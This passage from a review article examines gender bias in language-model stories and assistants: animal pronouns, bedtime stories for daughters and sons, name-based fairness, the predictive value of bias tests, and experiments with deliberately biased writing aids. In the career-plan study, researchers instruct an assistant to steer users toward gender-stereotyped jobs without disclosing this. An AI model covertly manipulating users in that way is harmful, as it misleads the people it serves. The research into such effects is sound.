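Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. There were 19 female dogs in the 3,400 dog stories and 8 female bears in the 3,400 bear stories. Mistral's model wrote nine females, all of them cats. Claude was the only model to write at least one female of every species.

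Even 513 may be slightly too many. When the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, they found that the software had labelled 95% of them correctly, but the "feminine" label was wrong for one in five of the stories that had it. They then reviewed the stories labelled as neutral or without a pronoun, but don't mention reviewing the feminine ones.

Temperature made little difference. Setting also had little effect on the share of females, which ranged from 1.6% in stores to 2.8% at the river. It was only 1.8% in the kitchen, which the researchers chose partly for its feminine associations. The masculine share varied more, from 31.6% at the river to 45.8% in stores, which matters for the comparison with people.

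### The same opening continued by people

The human stories came from the Pudding project, in which 1,327 people continued almost the same opening. The project hid the survey's purpose by presenting it as a follow-up to a 1980s study of "predictive tendencies". People made the animal masculine in 39.8% of their stories and feminine in 13.4%.

The models' overall masculine share, 40.6%, is almost identical to the human one, so neutral wording seems to have replaced female characters but not male ones. Finkley and colleagues also report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. But both comparisons use the models' stories from all four places and human stories from only the river, the one place given to people in the survey.

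In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the ratio of the human share to the models' share is 4.8 instead of six. The masculine share was 31.6%, about eight points below the human one, so neutral wording replaced some males too. The researchers restricted their significance test to the river stories and found a clear difference between models and people. Correcting for labelling errors would raise the ratio. If one in five of the models' female animals at the river was also labelled female by mistake, the ratio would be back at about six.

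The volunteers were readers of The Pudding who answered a call on social media or by email, with a chance to win merchandise, and more of them were women than men. Because they were not a random sample, they may have written more or fewer female animals than the general public would. In the published picture books, 31% of the animals were "she", a far higher share than the volunteers or the models produced, so the models differ even more from the books than from the volunteers.

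### Did neutral wording remove the females?

The paper's main argument is that prioritizing neutrality in a model can erase the people it was supposed to treat fairly. A developer might see that most of the animals have no gender and conclude that the bias is gone, although 95% of the animals that do have one are male. The researchers therefore recommend training models to spread genders more evenly across characters, not merely to avoid mentioning gender.

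The warning about how to read the numbers is sound, but it is less clear that neutral wording caused the shortage of females. In the human mix, a quarter of the gendered animals are female. If the models had started from that mix and replaced males and females with neutral animals at the same rate until 65.6% were neutral, about 8.7% of all the animals would still be female. Equal replacement therefore explains less than half of the drop from 13.4% in the human mix to the actual 2.8%.

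The dogs are stronger evidence that neutrality isn't the cause. At the river, the models left the dog without a gender in 35.9% of their stories, compared with 43.3% of the stories people wrote. If neutrality were the cause, the share of female dogs should be at least as high in the models' stories as in the human ones. But people made 12.7% of their dogs female, while the models wrote only 19 female dogs in all four settings. Even if all 19 had been at the river, they would be about 2% of the models' dogs there.

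The differences between models are also evidence against neutrality as the cause. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, and its gendered animals came closest to the human mix, with 22% female. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and wrote 36 males for every female. Six models are too few to prove that neutrality helps, but avoiding gender and choosing "he" seem to be separate tendencies. Neutral wording makes the preference for "he" harder to notice, and discouraging neutral wording might just produce more males.

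### A policy or ordinary English

The researchers speculate that developers use neutral wording as a safeguard against their models' known gender bias. Gillespie (2024) had made a similar guess in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* after testing three widely available tools, writing that their avoidance of gender was "almost certainly the result of interventions". In a statement from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh calls the idea "our hypothesis" and points out that researchers can test most of these models only from the outside.

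The researchers studied animals partly because they expected that developers had not prepared their models for animal stories, although they almost certainly had for stories about doctors and flight attendants. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, though both could be true if a general lesson about avoiding gender carries over from people to animals. But a general lesson should affect all the animals, and GPT-5.1 treated them very differently. It left 99.3% of its birds neutral, while more than 77% of its dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice were masculine. OpenAI's older model, GPT-4o, was also more neutral overall than GPT-5.1, so if the neutrality came from a safeguard, that safeguard had become weaker.

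Ordinary English usage may explain part of the pattern. *It/He/They/She* (Fischer and Spiehler, 2023) describes the usual rule, which is to call an animal "it" unless its sex is known. When Jane Goodall wrote her dissertation on chimpanzees at Cambridge in the 1960s, her supervisor replaced every "he" and "she" with "it". The American Psychological Association's 2019 style guide accepts gendered pronouns for an animal that has a name and a known sex, and the animals in these prompts had neither. People also used neutral wording most often for birds, in 64% of their stories.

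This can't be the whole explanation, because a bear that announces its travel plans is not an ordinary animal, and picture books almost never use "it" for such characters. The models followed the grammar-book rule more closely than the people in the survey, who wrote "it" in 17% of their stories and avoided pronouns in 26%. The models wrote a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", in 38% and avoided pronouns in 19%.

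Finkley and her colleagues tested only the finished OLMo 3 assistant. The model's base version is also public, so researchers could give it the same animal openings to see whether the preference for "it" was there before post-training.

### What readers make of a neutral character

There is also a good case for neutral wording. If a parent asks for a story about a bear without mentioning its gender, a model that writes "the bear" adds no assumption about gender, and the parent can still say "she" when reading aloud. Fischer and Spiehler also summarise philosophers' arguments for using neutral pronouns for people. These philosophers argue that gendered pronouns force speakers to mention gender when it is irrelevant, and may strengthen the belief that gender explains a person's character.

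This case is weaker if readers imagine the neutral character as male. In *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?*, Lindquist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén (2018) had 411 Americans read about a candidate for a job as an estate agent and pick the candidate's photo from two men and two women. When the text used "the applicant", 62.1% picked a man, and when it used singular "they", 68.4% did. The share was 44.0% with "he/she" and 49.5% with the invented pronoun "ze", neither clearly different from half.

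Results from other studies are more mixed. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, found that neutral nouns in French did not fully remove the bias towards men and that forms naming both genders worked better. They also review experiments in which neutral forms did just as well. Sweden's newer neutral pronoun, "hen", seems to help. Pacific Standard's *Using Gender-Neutral Pronouns May Reduce Sexism* describes research by the political scientists Tavits and Pérez in which using "hen" weakened the habit of equating people with men. The models used singular "they" for a character in only two of 23,800 stories, compared with about 3% of the human answers.

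None of these experiments used "it" for a talking animal, but their results suggest how much the share of female characters depends on the reader. If readers pictured 62% of the neutral animals as male, as Lindquist and colleagues' participants did with "the applicant", they would imagine a female in about 28% of the models' river stories and 31% of the human ones. If they behaved like the mothers in DeLoache and colleagues' study, the figures would fall to 7% and 16%. The models' figure is lower in both cases, but female animals come close to disappearing only if readers respond as the mothers did.

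A model could leave 57% of its animals without a gender, as these six did on average, and still divide the other 43% equally between "he" and "she". Developers would have to change how the model chooses a gender, because using neutral wording more often doesn't change that.

The choice of pronoun may matter more in longer stories. Samora and colleagues suspect people found it easier to stay neutral because their answers were so short, and the models were also limited to three sentences. Google's Gemini Storybook, which some parents already use, writes ten-page illustrated stories. If avoiding gender is harder at that length, many of the animals called "it" in this study would need another pronoun, and these models' results suggest it would usually be "he".

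## Stories written for a daughter, a son or a named user

A story request can reveal the gender of the person the story is for, as well as that of its characters. "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" gives the child's gender but not her interests. A chatbot that has stored only a user's first name has even less information. If a model writes differently for girls and boys, or for Mary and John, it is probably relying on what it has learned about each group.

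### The same request for a girl and a boy

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, had 16 models write short bedtime stories for a daughter and for a son. The models ranged from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt also named one of 12 storytellers, such as a father, a grandmother or a teacher, and one of 35 countries that the family came from. For every combination of model, storyteller and country, they requested five stories for each child, or 67,200 in all. They dropped refusals, failures and near-empty answers, which left 62,873 stories. Of these, 62,711 had a usable counterpart for the other child.

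Since the model, storyteller and country are the same on both sides of each comparison, any consistent difference must come from the child's gender. However, some of the wording is unnatural. The paper describes the children as daughters and sons, but in its template the storyteller speaks to "my [CHILD-GENDER] child", so some requests may have read "my female child". Older sisters and family doctors also tell bedtime stories to a child they call their own. This phrasing might draw more attention to gender than an ordinary request would.

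### About half a word per story

The main comparison uses two ideas from psychology, agency (pursuing goals and influencing events) and communion (caring for other people and getting along with them). A girl who builds a raft shows agency, and if she offers the ducks a ride, she also shows communion. The researchers used published dictionaries to count the words for both qualities, and for some narrower ones, in each whole story, whichever character the words described.

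| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, for daughters | Per 1,000 words, for sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

To combine the first two rows, the researchers took the logarithm of each ratio:

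G = ln(rate for sons / rate for daughters).

G is positive when a kind of word is more common in stories for sons. After a small adjustment for the mix of models, storytellers and countries, G is 0.082 for agency words and −0.069 for communion words. The difference is 0.151, and e^0.151 is 1.163, so the ratio of agency words to communion words is about 16% higher in stories for sons. Stories for sons have about 76 agency words for every 100 communion words, compared with about 65 in stories for daughters.

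The difference is small, though with so many stories it is certainly not due to chance. The paper's totals imply an average story of about 186 words. At that length, a daughter's story contains on average 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words, and a son's contains 6.5 and 8.6. Both kinds of word occur in more than 98% of the stories for either child. A parent who read one of each could not tell the difference from these words. A boy who heard such a story every night for a year would hear about 190 more agency words than his sister, who would hear about 2,200. The researchers didn't test whether this affects a child, and they say the study doesn't establish psychological harm.

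Sociability words showed the largest difference in count, with about one fewer in a son's story than in a daughter's. Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but the list had only eight words, which appeared 320 times in the whole collection. That is too few to say much about how models present work to children.

### Models, countries and storytellers

One of the smallest models produced too few usable stories to compare. The other 15 all used a higher ratio of agency to communion words in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and only Mistral 7B's difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, with a ratio about 50% higher for sons, while GPT-4.1's was about 8% higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the newest models in the study, so the pattern isn't confined to old or weak models.

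Models also reached similar scores in different ways. GPT-4.1 used almost the same number of agency words for both children but fewer communion words for sons. Google's Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and the same number of communion words for both. The combined score therefore doesn't show whether a model portrays sons as bolder than daughters or as less caring.

Averaged over the models, the differences between stories for sons and daughters went in the same direction for all 35 countries and all 12 storytellers, though single models sometimes reversed the pattern for particular countries. The increase in agency words for sons ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to 16% for families from Iran. These figures describe how models respond to a country's name, not how its people tell stories. The storyteller's gender made little difference to the results for agency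 and communion. It made more difference for sociability words, of which sons got 11% fewer than daughters from female storytellers and 18% fewer from male ones.

### What readers noticed

To check whether the word counts reflected the content of the stories, three reviewers read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair had more agency, communion, ability, work or family. All three were young Sinhala speakers with a background in engineering. They agreed fairly well, with scores of 0.76 to 0.80 on four of the five qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

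The reviewers' judgements matched the word counts well only for communion, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and none of these three was clearly above zero. Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the evidence for the agency half of the main result is weak. A girl who outwits a giant shows agency even if the story describes it in words that are not in the dictionary. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore interpret their results as differences in vocabulary rather than in what the characters do. They don't report whether the reviewers found more agency in the sons' stories, which would have been a more direct check.

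The researchers also had a recent OpenAI model judge the same pairs. Its agreement with the human reviewers was low (0.18 to 0.36 on a similar scale), so it would have been a poor substitute for them.

### Swapping the signal inside a model

The researchers then looked for the source of the difference inside Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 28 layers. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, which it passes to later layers. A simple classifier given the numbers from the end of the prompt could tell whether the story was for a daughter or a son more than 99% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the prompt had just stated it, and it doesn't show that the model uses those numbers when it chooses its words.

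To test that, the researchers replaced the numbers at the last token of a prompt for a son, in one layer, with those from the matching prompt for a daughter. They also did the reverse, and made random changes of the same size as a control. If these numbers carried the stereotype, the son's story should have become more like a daughter's. In 12 comparisons (three layers, two directions and both kinds of word), the swap had no detectable effect beyond that of the random changes.

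The test was precise enough to rule out a complete transfer. Without any swap, this model's stories for sons had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters. The confidence intervals for the swaps exclude effects larger than 3 words per 1,000 in either direction. But the swap changed only one position in the prompt, which still contained the word for the child's gender, and the model could use that word again each time it wrote a new one. The result therefore rules out one narrow explanation for one small model, and the mechanism remains unknown.

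### A story for a girl or a story about a girl

An earlier study, *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at the protagonists of such stories. It collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral, using requests such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other requests said "daughter" or "child", and many added the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did so for the rest.

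The protagonists had 55% more attributes related to appearance when the story was for a girl than when it was for a boy. The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, but physical attributes made up 12.7% of all attributes on average. If stories for girls and boys contributed equally to that average, the shares would be roughly 15% and 10%, and most of what the models wrote about a girl would still concern her feelings, mind or character. The size of the gap also depends on how GPT-4o listed the attributes, since it might be more likely to list a girl's hair than a boy's. Its lists were fairly close to the human ones overall, but Rooein and colleagues don't report this comparison separately for girls and boys.

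The words "flower", "garden" and "love" were more typical of stories for daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" of stories for sons. Among the protagonists' attributes, "hair", "gentle" and "imaginative" were associated with daughters, and "young", "adventurous" and "hero" with sons. No word's correlation with the child's gender was above 0.15, so each is only a weak sign of it. By comparison, the correlation between "desert" and a Middle Eastern parent was 0.87.

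Magical settings were also more common in stories for daughters (20%) than in those for sons (15%), as was wealth (8% compared with 3%). Princess stories may explain part of this. The figures need some caution because the same table gives identical results for Hindu parents and fathers in every column, which must be a mistake.

All three models also wrote stories for daughters that resembled one another slightly more than those for sons, with an average similarity of 52% for daughters and 48% for sons. This fits the finding by Gadhia and colleagues that OLMo 3 wrote less varied stories when the prompt asked for a woman. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends the approach to eight languages and is designed to separate the effect of the language from that of the family's culture.

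Neither bedtime study separates the listener's gender from the protagonist's. The summary of *Biased Tales* describes the 55% as a difference between protagonists who are girls and boys, while its conclusion describes it as one between stories written for girls and for boys. The prompts specified only the listener. If a model writes about a girl when the story is for a daughter, the usual differences between stories about girls and about boys will appear, even if the model has learned nothing separate about what girls like to hear. Comparing stories about girls written for daughters with stories about girls written for sons could show whether it has.

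If the difference comes from the hero, a father could ask for a story about a girl who builds rockets, whoever is listening. Leaving out the child's gender may still produce a story about a boy, because four of the five models tested by Masoudian and colleagues used mostly masculine words in simple children's stories when the prompt set no conditions.

Such tailoring also may not always be bias, since some parents mention a daughter because they want a heroine. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that, when a child's interests are unknown, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the story. That standard seems reasonable, and it allows a model to give girls more heroines. But counting words can't show whether a model meets it, as the researchers acknowledge, because a story with slightly fewer agency words may offer a girl just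 as many things to do.

### The user's name

A first name is a much weaker cue than "my daughter", and the user may not know that the model has it. ChatGPT can store a name from an earlier conversation, and in 2024 it had access to one in about 15% of a user's chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, tested whether the answers depended on the user's name. The researchers call this first-person fairness because it concerns the person using the chatbot rather than someone the chatbot is judging, as in a hiring audit.

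Researchers took real requests from ChatGPT users and generated new answers as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. They then had another language model compare the answers in pairs, with no indication of which answer was for which name. The model judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to the woman. Its judgments about gender closely matched those of human raters.

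A single pair can look stereotyped by accident, so the researchers subtracted the accidents:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it.

Suppose users ask for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get education projects half the time, 25% of the pairs will have a woman with education and a man with engineering, and 25% will have the reverse, so the net rate is zero. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the two figures are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%, which in this simple case equals the difference between 60% and 40%.

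Over a random sample of English requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for the models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% for stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. In the simple example, 2% would correspond to 51% against 49%. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

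These low rates are consistent with the bedtime stories, because the judge was told to ignore minor differences, and a shift of half a word per story would surely count as one. The study could also miss a harmless-looking pattern that appears only over many stories, so the researchers used a separate method that can find such patterns. Their example is stories whose protagonist has the same gender as the user.

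Eloundou and colleagues also compared finished models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the last part of their post-training. Across four models and several tasks, the finished models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants and gave Anthony one about chromosomes. The finished model answered 11 for both. The researchers note that two answers prove nothing, but the example suggests one way training can help. When a question has a correct answer and the model can produce it, the response need not depend on the user's name. This doesn't apply to stories, which have no correct answer.

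The models in the study are now old, and because the requests were private, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study exactly. It also covered only the first message of each chat. Its advantage is that it used messages people really sent, as few other tests of gender bias do.

### Whether short tests predict longer texts

Most tests of gender bias are far shorter than a story, and developers have treated them as evidence about a model in general. Google and Anthropic, for instance, described lower scores on a set of multiple-choice questions as a reduction in bias. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether a short test predicts what a model does in more realistic tasks, which they call RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

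The short test, like OpenAI's occupation test of GPT-3, used openings such as "accountant is". The three longer tasks asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a persona of someone in that job (a sketch of an imaginary user, of the kind product designers use), and a short text about such a worker for learners of English. All four tasks used the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the longer tasks, the researchers generated at least 30 texts per occupation and classed each as male or female by its pronouns.

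They calculated three scores from the probabilities or shares of male and female results:

- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the two shares, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share.
- Stereotype is the average of the share that fits the job's real majority minus the share that doesn't.

If a model makes 90% of its nurses women and 90% of its mechanics men, it scores 0.8 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 0.8 on stereotype. If it makes 90% of the characters in both jobs women, it scores 0.8 on neutrality, −0.8 on skew and 0 on stereotype.

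The researchers tested nine models, but the companies behind GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the probabilities needed for the short test. That left three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, a Google model. The table shows how well these seven models' ranking on the short test matched their ranking on each longer task.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
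| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. A developer who used the short test to pick the least biased of the three Llama 2 sizes would have been right in three of nine cases, the number expected from random guessing.

The lack of a significant correlation is only weak evidence against the short test. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so even a fairly useful test could easily fall short. The 0.57 for bedtime stories is compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one. The seven models also come from only two families, so they provide less information than seven unrelated models would. The low average correlation and the four negative values suggest that the short test is not a good predictor, but they don't establish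 that it is useless.

Lum and colleagues also compared individual occupations in the Llama 2 models, which gave them 40 points of comparison instead of seven, and again found little relation between the short test and the longer texts. Results on one longer task didn't predict results on another either. The average correlation between bedtime stories and personas was 0.04, and the highest for any pair of tasks was 0.18. Making a test longer and more realistic therefore doesn't make it a general test of bias.

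The result may partly reflect the particular short test used. Almost nobody writes "accountant is", and a chat model would rarely continue it with "he" or "girl". The score compares only the gendered words, so it may depend on tiny probabilities that have little to do with what the model normally writes. The result is good evidence against this kind of test but weaker evidence against short tests in general.

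The researchers' method of choosing the least biased model is also flawed. For both skew and stereotype, they picked the model with the lowest score, even when that score was negative. By this rule, a model that made every worker a woman would have the best possible skew. This doesn't affect the correlations, but it makes comparisons of the "least biased" models hard to interpret, especially now that many chat models write more women than men.

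### How much depends on the wording

Lum and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the short test and ten of each longer task on the Llama 2 models. For example, one wording asked for a story about a "young person" instead of a "child". Scores varied significantly more between wordings of the short test than between those of a longer task. Averaging over the ten wordings did not make the short test a better predictor, so sensitivity to wording can't be the only reason it predicted poorly.

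OpenAI's study also found that a small change in a prompt's wording could change the result. When users asked ChatGPT for "5" projects for ECE, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the mix of education and engineering projects differed between a female and a male name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so someone who had tried only one of these prompts could have reported either a stereotype or none.

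A result from one template may not hold for templates that nobody has tested, even when the models write long texts. The daughter and son study varied the country and the storyteller, and its main finding held for all of them, but it kept the rest of the sentence fixed. It shows that 15 models use somewhat different words for girls and boys when asked in that way, but not how large the difference is when a parent describes the child's hobbies or asks for a funnier ending.

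Lum and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts lack the variety of real requests, and recommend collections of real conversations such as WildChat, which is public. OpenAI's researchers used WildChat for the examples they published, and released the instructions for simulating a ChatGPT user with a given name or profile. Outside researchers could use these to repeat much of the name study on newer models, and to test "I have a daughter" in the same way.

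## Whether biased suggestions change what people write

The studies of stories so far measured what models write on their own. These patterns affect people only if they use the text, for example by accepting a suggestion as they write, or if reading it changes how they see women and men. Two experiments published in 2026 show that biased suggestions can change what people write, at least when researchers deliberately bias the suggestions. The evidence about readers comes from stories and other media made by people.

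### Word suggestions on a phone keyboard

Many phones suggest the next word above the keyboard. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested whether these suggestions affect the characters people invent. They registered their plan in advance, then had 414 people each write seven very short stories on their phones. Each story continued an opening such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Seventy-four participants wrote without suggestions, and the other 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time.

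A small chat model, Llama 2, generated the suggestions using hidden instructions about the character. In some stories it suggested words that followed a stereotype, such as "he" for the doctor, and in others words that challenged it. Each person got a random mix, because someone who saw only female doctors and presidents might have guessed the study's purpose. A larger model then classified each character's gender and personality, and its classifications agreed well with those of ten graduate students.

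About 45% of the median participant's words matched a suggestion, and more than a quarter of participants took over 90% of the words in at least one story from the suggestions. But the participants were paid crowd workers completing someone else's story, and people writing for themselves may be choosier. Participants with only elementary English overrode fewer suggestions than any other group, so biased suggestions may affect less fluent writers more.

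The table shows how often characters went against the stereotype. The shares are calculated from the paper's ratios and leave out characters with no stated gender. Joe and Sherry are each about to get married.

| Characters | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Challenging suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectives who are women | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| Presidents who are women | 6% | 3% | 30% |
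| Doctors who are women | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Joe's partners who are men | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Sherry's partners who are women | 15% | 11% | 41% |

Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference to any of these characters. Suggestions that challenged the stereotype had a significant effect on all of them except Joe's partner, but no character reached an even split, even when every suggestion challenged the stereotype. Some of the figures for unaided writers come from very few stories. For example, the 14% for doctors represents 3 women and 19 men.

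Suggesting a female character sometimes led more people to write about women without leading fewer to write about men. According to counts reconstructed from the paper's test statistics, it raised the share of stories with a female doctor from 4% to 20%, while the share with a male doctor stayed at about 25%. The women mostly replaced doctors whose gender would have gone unmentioned. In stories about presidents, the share with a man fell from 59% to 35%, but the share with a woman rose only from 4% to 15%, apparently because many writers who were offered a female president avoided mentioning gender.

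### Were writers more resistant to challenging suggestions?

Baumler and Daumé conclude that the two kinds of suggestion don't influence people equally. Participants rejected words that would make a character a woman more often than words that would make the character a man. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations for detectives, 0.44 for presidents and 0.18 for doctors. A yes-or-no decision has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so these differences are at most about 24, 22 and 9 percentage points.

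A higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that challenging suggestions influence writers less. Suppose one writer in three accepts whatever gender the keyboard suggests, and the other two write what they would have written anyway. Without suggestions, 13% of the detectives are women. Stereotyped suggestions would lower that share to 9% and challenging ones would raise it to 42%, matching the table. In this example, both kinds of suggestion influence writers equally, and people reject "she" more often only because most of them already planned to write about a man.

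The same rule comes close for doctors and for Sherry's partner. It predicts 38% for both female presidents and Joe marrying a man, but the actual figures were 30% and 25%. Writers may have resisted those two ideas, though the numbers are small. For the other characters, the stereotyped results may mostly reflect what people would have written anyway.

By interpolating between their two extremes, Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested male and female detectives equally often, 25.5% of the detectives in people's stories would be women. That would nearly match the real American share, 26.3% in 2023, but would fall far short for a developer who wanted equal numbers of men and women. The researchers didn't test such a keyboard, and they suspect that suggestions that challenge the stereotype would work less well if "he" and "she" appeared side by side.

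### Personality and beliefs

The suggestions had less consistent effects on personality. When the model suggested a threatening president, only 8 of 162 stories contained one. When it suggested a threatening female president, people wrote more female presidents but made them benevolent. In stories about a student called Abby, however, suggestions that she was competitive made competitive Abbys more common by 0.67 standard deviations. Suggestions that she was unassertive, which fit the stereotype, had a similar effect (0.56).

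Some differences appeared that the researchers had not asked the model to produce. In stories about a town hall meeting, written with the model's suggestions, a character called Thomas came across as more of a leader than one called Rebecca, by 0.42 standard deviations. The model's own bias may have caused this gap. The gap wasn't significant among people who wrote without suggestions, but that group was too small to show that the suggestions were responsible.

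At the end of the study, after a one-minute break, participants rated how warm, competent and conservative their closest friends considered women and men to be. Ratings didn't differ clearly between people who had seen suggestions and people who hadn't. This is weak evidence that suggestions leave beliefs unchanged, because the group without suggestions was small. Everyone else also saw a mix of suggestions that fit stereotypes and suggestions that challenged them, so the effects could have cancelled out.

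### Career plans written with a biased assistant

A chat assistant can suggest a whole argument instead of one word. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student read one of four short biographies, which gave the graduate either a man's or a woman's name and pronouns. The student then wrote at least 200 words about a suitable career and the graduate's strengths, preferred style of work and likely difficulties.

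The researchers randomly assigned the students to work without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers instructed the neutral assistant to consider only experience and skills, and the biased one to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones without disclosing this. All students worked in a supervised lab, and those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages.

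The researchers measured bias in two ways. The first, the agency score, is the share of an essay's sentences that a classifier labels as showing agency (such as pursuing a goal) rather than communion (such as cooperating). The second is the share of essays that recommend a stereotyped job, meaning one where more than 60% of American workers share the graduate's gender. Before involving students, the researchers had the model write 1,600 essays by itself to check that the biased instructions worked.

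| Essays written by | Agency score, male graduates | Agency score, female graduates | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, neutral instructions | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 35% |
| Model, biased instructions | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 74% |
| Students without AI | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Students with neutral assistant | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 39% |
| Students with biased assistant | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 71% |

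The bias carried over into the students' essays. Students who used the biased assistant recommended stereotyped jobs almost as often as the model did by itself, and significantly more often than either of the other groups. They softened the model's descriptions somewhat, with an agency gap of 0.24 compared with the model's 0.34. Nearly all of the change was in essays about women. The result held among the male students alone, who made up 72% of the sample.

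### What the neutral assistant did

Under neutral instructions, the model recommended typically male jobs to men and women at the same rate, 67.5%. Only the recommendations to men count as stereotyped. The published figures imply that the model recommended typically female jobs to about 3% of the women, and averaging 67.5% and 3% gives its score of about 35%. That score therefore mostly reflects jobs that the model recommended just as often to women. Under biased instructions, it recommended typically female jobs to 93.5% of the women, while the share of men given typically male recommendations fell to 54.5%. The whole increase in the score from 35% to 74% therefore came from the women.

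A model that ignored gender could score anywhere from 0% to 50% on this measure, depending on how many of its recommended jobs are mostly done by one gender, so the lower scores are hard to interpret. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce students' own stereotyping, because the score was 39% with the neutral assistant and 45% without AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a student could also lower the score by recommending more jobs with a balanced workforce.

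The agency gap also shrank with the neutral assistant, from 0.12 to 0.03, but mainly because the men's scores fell while the women's hardly changed. The neutral assistant may have helped, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

Whether recommending typically male jobs to everyone is a bias depends on the definition. The neutral model treated women and men alike, but it rarely recommended jobs such as nursing or teaching to anyone, even though the biographies balanced achievement with caring and cooperation. The researchers call this a default male bias, which a test that only compares recommendations for women and men would not detect.

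### How far the result goes

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, students wrote essays recommending a career and had to consult an assistant that had been told which careers to suggest. The researchers measured the essays and not what students believed afterwards, so the experiment doesn't establish their claim that students can unknowingly internalise stereotypes through an assistant. Students could have produced the same result just by writing down the assistant's advice.

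None of the 83 students who used an assistant reported noticing anything unusual. But each wrote about only one graduate, so they couldn't see what the assistant would have recommended for the same person with a different name, and real users usually can't either.

The experiment also doesn't show how much bias people pick up from ordinary assistants, because the researchers told one version to stereotype and the other not to. They cite an earlier study by Wambsganss and others, in which students wrote peer reviews in German with AI help. It found no significant gender bias in the suggestions or the students' texts. The two studies suggest that the effect depends on how biased the assistant is, which varies by model and task.

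### Children who heard stereotyped stories

One of the better experiments on whether biased text changes its readers is *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which included 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a North American science centre. A researcher read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl growing up. In the stereotyped version, the boys loved maths and went into jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and went into jobs such as writer. Another version swapped the genders, and a control version was about swimming and tennis.

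The children then took a sorting test. In one round, they pressed the same button for pictures of boys and words about maths, and another for girls and words about reading. In the other round, the pairings were swapped. Researchers say a child who is faster when maths goes with boys has an implicit stereotype, an automatic association that the child may not consciously believe.

Children who had heard the stereotyped stories associated maths with boys more strongly than those who had heard the swapped ones, by 0.49 standard deviations (a medium-sized effect), and more strongly than the control group, by 0.30. Children who had heard the swapped stories scored 0.21 lower than the control group, but this difference wasn't significant. The comparison between the two story groups is the most reliable, because the researchers tested the control group a few months later instead of assigning children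 to it at random.

The stories did not significantly affect how strongly children associated maths with themselves, how much they said they liked it, or how good they thought they were at it. The test came right after stories that paired boys with maths, as one of its rounds also did, so it may have measured a fresh memory more than a lasting belief. Block and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts, but they cite research on adults in which the effects of similar exercises on racial bias disappeared within a day.

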